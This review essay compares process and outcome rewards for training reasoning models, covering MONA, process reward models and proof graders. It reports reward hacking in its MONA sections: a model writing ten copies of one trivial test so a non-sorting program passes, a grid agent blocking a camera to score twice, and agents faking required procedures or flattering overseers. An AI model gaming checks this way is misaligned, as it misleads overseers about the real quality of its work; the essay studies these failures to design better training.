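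The paper calls these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that specialists had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. That reasoning works only when shortcuts are common. With those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true share was below about 30%, because it would wrongly flag more clean solutions than it missed shortcuts. Most of the models fall in that range, so their exact shares could be too high or too low. These errors are much less likely to explain why the share rises with difficulty.

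Some of the disapproval is also a matter of taste. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A match proves that the answer is right, because a number has only one factorisation into primes, yet Ren and colleagues class the method as a shortcut that fails to establish the answer. The search does avoid the number theory that the problem was meant to test, which gives an examiner good reason to mark it down but doesn't matter to someone who just needs the primes.

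Forbidding shortcuts shows roughly how much models' accuracy depends on them. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to derive their answers or admit that they could not. As the instructions became stricter, measured accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost score had come from shortcuts, and the models mostly replaced these with an admission that they could not solve the problem. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. Because the experiment changed the instructions and not the training, it shows what the models could already do by the approved method, not what they might learn.

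### How MONA works

The answer was right in these examples, but approval matters more when the measure of success can be gamed, particularly by a plan that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high reward. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to work even if the overseer can't detect the hack.

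Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase

reward now + expected reward from all later actions.

If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, the algorithm strengthens it, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be.

After each action in training, the overseer considers the situation and estimates how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The algorithm adds this estimate to the immediate reward and updates the agent as if that one action were a complete episode, so rewards from later steps don't affect the update for an earlier one.

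MONA's optimisation is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to prepare for something ten steps away if the overseer sees the point of preparing. The overseer must not base the estimate of an action's usefulness on what happened after it, because the later reward would then influence training through the estimate. This rules out rollout labels such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, which record whether continuations reach the right answer. MONA therefore uses a person's forecast of usefulness instead of a measurement, and people's forecasts are often poor.

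In theory the method can still do better than copying a person. Suppose the estimate exactly equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this signal does at least as well as the expert. At each step it takes the action that would lead to the best result if the expert took over afterwards, which may be better than the action the expert would have chosen. If the estimate instead assumes perfect actions from then on, the agent also acts perfectly. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate for every action the agent might take, including ones the expert would never have considered.

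### Ten copies of one test

In the clearest experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a description of a small Python problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the output a correct program should return. Another copy of Gemini rated each test from 0 to 1 for whether the input was allowed and the output correct, but not for whether the tests covered the problem. The first model then wrote the program. Its reward for the program was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much.

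The researchers trained ten runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards the step that wrote the tests. They measured the programs' true quality with separate tests that the model never saw.

For the first 300 to 400 updates, both kinds of training made the model a better programmer, but the tests the two models wrote already differed slightly. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, the ordinary model tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences and a string containing only a space.

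After about 500 updates, the ordinary model had found an easier way to earn reward. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduced its penalty by 0.016. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary model repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but it did worse on the hidden tests.

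The overseer approved of sensible tests and trivial ones about equally. Ten copies of one correct test would get full marks, and trivial tests were, if anything, safer, since the MONA model's more varied tests contained some mistakes. The model had started out writing fairly sensible tests, and it kept doing so because MONA had removed the reward for abandoning them.

This is also why adding approval to an ordinary reward may not be enough. The models in the ordinary runs were rewarded for every step, as process supervision recommends, and still learned the trick. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when earlier steps also get credit for later rewards, step rewards teach a model to look good at each step while still pursuing the high score at the end. In the formula, a larger λ doesn't help if the hack earns as much approval as the honest method.

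The experiment made the problem easy to see. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the programming tasks to improve, and they knowingly left coverage out of the ratings. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits within one step. The model could have written a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, entirely within the programming step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than an overseer can judge reliably.

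### When approval comes from results

In another experiment, on simulated loan applications, the model could raise its measured reward by using a method the researchers did not want. The model given ordinary training learned that method. The model trained with MONA kept to the intended method and so scored lower on the measured reward.

The researchers then let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval, instead of asking for a judgment of the step. The unwanted method came back, even though the training was still short-sighted, because the approval now reflected which steps led to rewarded results.

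Approval can therefore depend to varying degrees on what the agent would do next. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, used in the main experiments, the overseer asks whether it would help the agent, without looking at what the agent does next. An overseer could go further and consult a prediction market or simulate the rest of the task. If the overseer plays out the task for real, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall along this scale, though they didn't test every point on it.

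The shopping experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues seems to clash with this result, but it concerns a different failure. In that experiment, feedback given after a simulated outcome produced a more honest chatbot than immediate approval did. The chatbot had won approval by making a product sound better than it was, and seeing the outcome exposed the exaggeration. In the loan task, the outcome measure itself rewarded the wrong method. Showing an overseer the results therefore helps when the results are trustworthy and the agent's claims are not, but does harm when the agent has learned to exploit the results.

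### Is the alignment tax negative?

A safer method's alignment tax is the performance lost by using it. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it is safer and also works better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the same work, limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" and said that nobody knew how far it would generalise. If the claim holds, developers have no commercial reason to avoid rewarding reasoning that people endorse.

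The evidence was that the process reward model (PRM) chose right answers more often than the outcome-trained reward model did. But the model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on either reward model's scores, so the result can't show what a model would lose or gain by learning to write only what people approve. One would expect any loss in performance to come from that training.

Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision had no advantage over outcome supervision in final answers, and Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data. In Lightman's smaller experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and did better only as the number of labelled solutions grew.

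Experiments that train the model that writes the solutions have had mixed results. In the 2022 study, a model that had first learned to imitate human solutions got 17.6% of answers wrong by majority vote after further training on PRM scores, compared with 20.2% after further training on right answers. But training on scores from the outcome-trained reward model worked nearly as well, with 17.8% wrong, so the human step labels may not explain the improvement. The rubric rewards of Mang and colleagues raised both soundness and accuracy. However, DeepSeek's R1 performed slightly worse when rewarded for keeping to one language, and OpenAI's models gained less accuracy when they had to write solutions that a smaller model could check.

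Rewarding approved steps probably doesn't have a single effect on performance. Where the approved method is also the one that works, as in most school mathematics, approval gives the model more detailed feedback than the answer does, and the model learns faster. Where a rejected method works better, approval lowers performance. The effect can also depend on the measure. In the programming experiment, MONA did worse than rewarding results on the reward that the researchers measured in training, but better on the hidden tests.

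### When is the price worth paying?

Uesato and colleagues propose using feedback on outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and feedback on the process otherwise. Outcome feedback therefore suits a program that must pass a thorough set of tests. Process feedback suits teaching, because a pupil needs the working as much as the answer. It also suits answering factual questions for someone who can't check the answer without seeing the sources. *FaithMed* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medicine, where a right answer is little indication that the model followed the evidence it had found. It scores each step against a rubric and compares it only with steps taken when similar evidence was available.

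Approving actions one at a time also removes a reason to tamper with what is being measured. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction can get more reward by nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action when it happens, a later change in the user's tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still change those tastes, but its training would not encourage it to.

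Training on approval misses good methods that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to learn something like AlphaGo's Move 37, because its value surprised the experts. If experts share a false belief about what works, as the website designers in the A/B tests seem to have done, a model trained on their approval will learn that belief too and never correct it from its results, whereas a model trained on outcomes might discover the mistake.

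An agent can learn to pursue approval itself. Under MONA, an agent still gains by making an action look more useful than it is, so the method does not prevent flattery, which takes only one step. An agent can imitate a required procedure just as easily. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call the tools they are supposed to use and then ignore the results. Someone checking the steps would still see the right procedure in the right order.

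For these reasons Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward afterwards. They would use MONA for a safety property so important that even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, when nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

### A classifier in place of the overseer

MONA worked in the programming experiment even though the model that rated the tests ignored coverage. But the original paper tried only a few ways of constructing the approval and left a fuller comparison to later work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began that comparison with the simplest of the original tasks, in which an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score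 twice.

In the data released with the original paper, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After training with MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two small classifiers, one that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one that predicted whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it completed the task in only 11.9% of games.

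Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. With more training the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to block the camera. Someone also had to identify the hack to train the classifiers, and MONA is supposed to work without that knowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether approval learned from examples can teach the task without also teaching the hack. The perfect approval in the original came from solving the grid exactly, which nobody can do for a mathematical proof or a large program.

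## Can approval and usefulness be combined in one training signal?

In the odd-number sum, people approve the step that counts the terms, which is useful, and reject the miscount, which is not. They also approve the remark that all the terms are odd, although it does nothing, and a strict marker would reject the guess of 50², although it helps. Proposals for combining the two signals differ mainly in how they treat the remark and the guess.

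### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues filtered the training data for a process reward model (PRM), keeping only solutions where rollouts and a model judge put the first error in the same place or both found none. About 40% of their 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on the filtered solutions found errors in ProcessBench about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The three PRMs hardly differed at choosing answers. Filtering reduces the computation needed for training but increases the computation needed for labelling, because every solution needs both sets of labels.

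The filter drops solutions on which the judge and the rollouts disagree, without settling which is right, so the PRM isn't trained on them. If a solution contains the guess of 50² and the judge rejects it, some continuations will almost certainly still succeed, so the solution is dropped. The miscount is often dropped too, because 57% of the time at least one of eight continuations recovers from it, and the rollouts then don't mark it as the first error. The errors that remain are mostly ones the model cannot repair. The remark about odd numbers passes both tests and counts as good.

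In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and compared hard labels with the exact share of continuations that succeeded. The choice made little difference before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. This is probably because a label confirmed by the judge is close to a judgment of whether the step is valid, while the exact share mostly adds information about how hard the rest of the problem is. Agreement filtering therefore gives a better measure of validity but doesn't add a measure of progress.

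### Two scores for each step

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, kept both signals. Their model, BiRM, gives a partial solution one score, g, for the correctness of the steps so far and another, h, for the probability of success from there. It ranks solutions by

score = g + βh,

where β sets the weight of the forecast. The idea comes from the search algorithm A*, which adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come.

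The training set had about 225,000 solutions, 15 for each question. The targets for g came from the language model DeepSeek-V3, which judged the steps, and the targets for h were the share of eight rollouts that succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 could also call a step "unnecessary", meaning valid but no help in solving the problem. The targets for g had only two values, and the paper doesn't explain which one these steps received, so g may partly reflect whether a step makes progress.

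Whether the useful guess outranks the useless remark depends on the weight β. Suppose g is 1 for a step the judge accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The remark then scores 1 + 0.60β and the guess scores 0.95β, so the guess ranks higher only if β is above about 2.9. Chen and colleagues set β separately for each model and problem set. For their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 1.5 on grade-school problems, 3.0 on competition problems and 3.5 on Chinese exam questions. The guess would outrank the remark under the last two weights but not the first. If the researchers chose β by looking at test results, their reported gains are somewhat too high.

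The next table gives the accuracy of best-of-N selection, averaged over the three problem sets and over N = 128, 256 and 512.

| How the solution was chosen | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.1% | 63.6% | 46.4% |
| Correctness of steps only | 59.9% | 66.3% | 51.5% |
| Rollout estimates only | 59.0% | 66.3% | 51.3% |
| Both (BiRM) | 61.0% | 68.3% | 54.1% |

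All the models in the comparison had the same number of training solutions and candidates, but BiRM was trained on two labels per step and the others on one. On competition problems, increasing the number of candidates from 128 to 512 lowered the 7-billion-parameter PRM's accuracy from 60.3% to 58.4% but raised BiRM's from 62.4% to 63.4%. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that a wrong one gets a high score on a single measure, but it is harder for a wrong one to score highly on two measures at once.

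Chen and colleagues used BiRM only to choose solutions and guide search, and didn't train a solution-writing model against it. If g + βh were summed over the steps of a trace, it would reward every empty line, because both terms measure a level rather than the change a step makes.

### Rewarding progress under a second model

Setlur and colleagues leave approval out. They add a bonus for usefulness to the reward for a right answer, and they measure it with a second model, the prover. The effective reward for a step is

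V(after the step) + α × [V_prover(after the step) − V_prover(before it)],

where V without a subscript is the success probability of the policy in training and α sets the size of the bonus. They call a model that predicts the part in brackets a process advantage verifier.

The prover has to differ from the policy because reinforcement learning already compares each step with what the policy would typically have written. After that comparison, the first term acts like the step's advantage, A. If the policy were its own prover, the whole reward would act like A + αA, which pushes the model in the same direction as the reward for answers alone.

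One convenient prover is the policy itself with several attempts. If it succeeds with probability V in one attempt, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ. Suppose a good step on a hard problem raises V from 0.05 to 0.15, an increase of 0.10. With four attempts, the same step raises the probability of success from 0.19 to 0.48, an increase of 0.29. With 128 attempts, success is nearly certain before and after the step, so the step makes almost no difference. In the search experiments, four attempts worked best for most models.

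A prover can also be weaker than the policy. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover both for a policy of its own size and for one with 9 billion. According to the paper's theorem, a prover helps more when its advantages vary widely across the steps the policy might take. It helps less when it ranks those steps in the opposite order from the policy's own advantages, because it may then reward steps that only the prover can exploit.

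Rewarding the change in V, rather than its value, also matters. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the value of V under a strong prover, the policies they trained only rephrased the question. A strong prover succeeds after any rephrasing, so every rephrasing scored well. Under the progress bonus, a rephrasing and the remark about odd numbers both get nothing, while the guess of 50² gets nearly as much as counting the terms. The bonus does not depend on whether a reader would accept the step, and MONA's rule against approval computed from results would exclude it.

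At equal test-time compute, searching with this reward was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome-trained reward model to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with rewards from the outcome-trained model, and the policy needed about a sixth to a fifth as many samples. Those figures exclude the continuations needed to train the verifier, so the whole process may not have taken less computing.

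*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compares PRMs trained from the same base model on the same 80,000 solutions, labelled in different ways. Adding the progress term to ordinary rollout labels raised the overall score on PRMBench, which tests for redundant steps among other flaws, from 38.8 to 49.6, and accuracy on competition problems from 45.4% to 47.2%. Labelling took 17% longer and generated 2.4 times as much text.

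Lee and colleagues also propose a faster estimate of usefulness that needs no rollouts. It measures how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer and subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. This scored 58.8 on PRMBench while using 16% of the time and 2% of the generated text that rollout labels needed. Like other methods that measure the answer's probability immediately after a step, it may undervalue plans, and they did find that their labels were noisy for the earliest steps.

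### Step rewards that depend on the answer

Another group of methods keeps approval but lets the result limit its influence. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to write programs with the reward

format + outcome + (outcome × quality).

The format term is 1 for a properly laid-out response. The outcome is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning, and it adds to the reward only if the program passes. The quality score comes from a model trained on pairs of reasoning traces, in which a language model had deliberately improved or damaged the facts, the rigour or the coherence. The score imitates human approval, but it also penalises redundancy. An earlier version of the paper called this method Posterior-GRPO.

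On programming tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% with this reward and 54.9% with the format and outcome terms alone. In mathematics, the figures were 51.5% and 48.0%. The policies in each comparison started from the same model and trained on the same problems, but ReCode also needed a trained reward model to score the reasoning. When Fan and colleagues rewarded reasoning quality whether or not the program worked, the quality score rose almost to its maximum within 50 updates while the programs stopped improving.

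Rewarding step quality only when the final answer is correct reduces how much accuracy a model might give up for approval, but doesn't eliminate the loss. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and quality adds 1 point for an approved method and 0 for method B, which people reject but which succeeds 90% of the time. If the quality points always count, an approved method that never succeeds scores 1.0 and beats B's average of 0.90. If they count only after success, an approved method averages twice its success rate, so it beats B once it succeeds more than 45% of the time. The model could still give up half its accuracy. The possible loss is smaller when the quality scores are closer together. In one example from the paper, reasoning from the two trained models scored 0.22 and 0.06. With those scores, the approved method would have to succeed at least 78% of the time to beat B.

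In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the PRM to choose which solutions to train on, but based the reward only on each solution's answer. Their method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs. Among solutions with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step score, and gives a lower rank to any with only one step or too many. Among solutions with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or the lowest-scoring ones.

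| Training | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| PRM scores added to the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, wrong answers kept at random | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers kept | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Adding the PRM's scores to the reward for right answers made all three models perform worse than rewarding right answers alone did, and their responses grew long and repetitive. Using the scores to choose among right answers helped all three models, but using them to choose among wrong answers as well hurt the Llama model, possibly because its writing differed too much from the solutions the PRM was trained on.

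Ye and colleagues also made the fairest compute comparison among these methods, counting sampling, training and PRM scoring together. At equal compute, PROF still beat training on answers alone by nearly two percentage points.

The filter was fairly weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of those that a Claude model judged to have flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. After training, 6% of right answers contained flaws, compared with 8% without PROF. The filter also tends to drop solutions that succeed through an unusual step. The model then misses a chance to learn the step, but it gets no negative reward for using it.

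Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the reward for well-written solutions that end in a wrong answer. They take each wrong attempt's score from the process reward model (PRM) and subtract the average score of all wrong attempts at the same problem. In one example, the model had to maximise a ratio of sums of products in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got ¾, below the true maximum of about 0.81. The PRM gave this solution 0.736, and wrong attempts averaged 0.643, so its bonus fell to 0.093.

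A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 74.9% on a set of competition problems, compared with 69.7% when trained on answers alone with twice as many attempts per problem. But a 7-billion-parameter PRM had to score the attempts, so using fewer of them didn't necessarily reduce the total computing.

The method still relies entirely on the PRM when every attempt fails, because the final answers then can't distinguish one attempt from another. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) instead removes the process reward in that case. It rewards correct thoughts and penalises incorrect ones only within correct solutions, in proportion to the share of attempts that succeed. The model therefore remains free to explore hard problems but is penalised for false starts on easy ones.

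Some recent reward designs give less credit for recovering from a mistake. In its mathematics experiments, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives no step reward to any step after the first wrong one. If a model miscounts the odd numbers and then corrects itself, the correction raises its chance of success by 0.88 but is rewarded only through the final answer.

The table shows what each design would do with the four steps in the odd-number sum.

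| Design | Counting the terms | Remark that all are odd | Guess of 50², if the judge rejects it | Miscount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | Good label | Good label | Solution dropped | Bad label, or solution dropped if a rollout recovers |
| Two scores added | Highest score | Fairly high score | Depends on β | Lowest score |
| Progress under a second model | Bonus | No bonus | Bonus | Penalty |
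| Quality paid after a right answer | Extra reward if the answer is right | May earn extra reward if the answer is right | Little beyond the answer reward | Little beyond the answer reward, if the model recovers |
| PROF | Helps keep a successful solution | Can help keep a successful solution | Makes a successful solution easier to drop | Makes a successful solution easier to drop |

Only the progress bonus separates the useful remark from the useless one without a judge, and it does so by leaving validity out of the score. In the other designs, the reward for an empty step depends on how the judge or PRM scores it.

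### One text for the model and another for the reader

Developers can also avoid the conflict by rewarding only results and giving readers a separate explanation. The reasoning can then include guesses, false starts and corrections if they lead to right answers. OpenAI took this approach with its o1 model in 2024. It showed users a summary of the reasoning and argued in its announcement that training the reasoning to match users' preferences would make it less useful for monitoring the model.

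This removes the pressure to write steps that merely look good, but it doesn't discourage shortcuts. A fluent summary can also hide that the trace never justified the answer, which matters most to someone who wants a proof, because they need the argument itself.

### Legal steps in Lean

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write proofs in a formal language and a program checks them. The program's approval is as close to a pure measure of validity as any signal gets, because it isn't affected by fatigue, a preference for familiar styles or doubts about how much a student may assume, as a human grader's can be.

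It also gives almost no information about progress. A model can prove that 1 = 1 over and over, with every step valid, and get no closer to the result. Another valid step replaces the statement to be proved with a contradiction. This is the right move if the assumptions conflict with each other, but if they are consistent, the proof cannot be completed from there.

A Lean prover therefore has to learn separately which legal steps are worth trying. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof's network to propose steps and estimate how promising each position was, and AlphaProof used both in its search. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that AlphaProof and a geometry program together came within one point of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They add that such systems relied on dependable checking to build large training sets and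 to search among the many possible steps.

The two signals don't need to be weighted against each other here because they serve different purposes. The checker rules out illegal steps, and the estimate of success guides the search. The reward is given only when the whole statement is proved, so irrelevant text and true statements that don't complete the proof earn nothing.

### Proofs in ordinary language

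Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with the same certainty. A proof may also have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often declared them correct. They therefore used a grader's approval of the whole proof as the outcome to reward.

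Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but details were wrong or missing, and 0 if they had a fatal error or gap. A model called the verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. It could get full reward for predicting the right score even if it invented the problems, so researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its predicted scores. These figures may overstate the improvement because the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality of the reports.

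The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. If both parts follow the required format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-assessment).

A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by correctly explaining why it fails, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. If the proof has small gaps, the model can earn up to 0.62 by assessing it honestly and at most 0.50 by claiming that it is complete.

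The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs. The model used heavy search at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training reward.

Grading a whole proof treats the four kinds of step differently from grading each step. A true but empty remark doesn't lower the score of a complete proof or raise the score of an incomplete one. Under the grading prompt reproduced in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), initial observations, or restating the problem without real progress, generally earn no points out of seven. A complete and correct proof earns all seven, even if it follows abandoned wrong attempts.

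Guessing 50² would lose marks in a final proof, which is fair when the argument is the goal. But the verifier checks only the proof for soundness, and the private reasoning is judged only by the result it leads to. The model can therefore guess the rule from three cases while it explores, then prove it with n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1.

This design depends entirely on the grader. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. They had the verifier assess each proof many times and gave the proof the lowest score from any assessment, provided that the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments with that score. If no assessment found a real problem, the proof scored 1. In their checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But such graders can miss errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a system, built by Moshkov and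 colleagues at NVIDIA, that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Both the verifier used during the search and a separate panel of models put the score at about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The error was small, but both sets of model graders made it, so adding more judges of the same kind might not have caught it.

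### What developers say they use

In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels would not scale. Third, using a PRM encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but thought their benefits too small to justify the extra resources in large-scale reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their survey of the wider literature.

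DeepSeek partly reversed this position ten months later. *DeepSeekMath-V2* again rewards a model using a trained judge of its reasoning, which R1's developers had tried to avoid. But the judge gives one score to the whole proof, so nobody has to divide it into steps or decide how to add up their scores. The meta-verifier and repeated retraining are meant to prevent reward hacking, but they bring back the complexity that R1's developers had complained about.

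Later projects have used similar methods. The NVIDIA team used DeepSeek's reward without the self-assessment part, so it trained its proof writer on the proof score alone. It used 9,597 problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model on about 5,000 olympiad-level problems, with rubrics for marking the proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses DeepSeek's cycle of writing, checking and revising at test time.

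None of these projects went back to rewarding individual steps, although researchers still publish methods for doing so. The evidence comes mainly from developers who release their models, because the companies with the strongest closed models publish few details of their rewards. Developers who report their methods usually check the answer if there is one and otherwise grade the whole argument.
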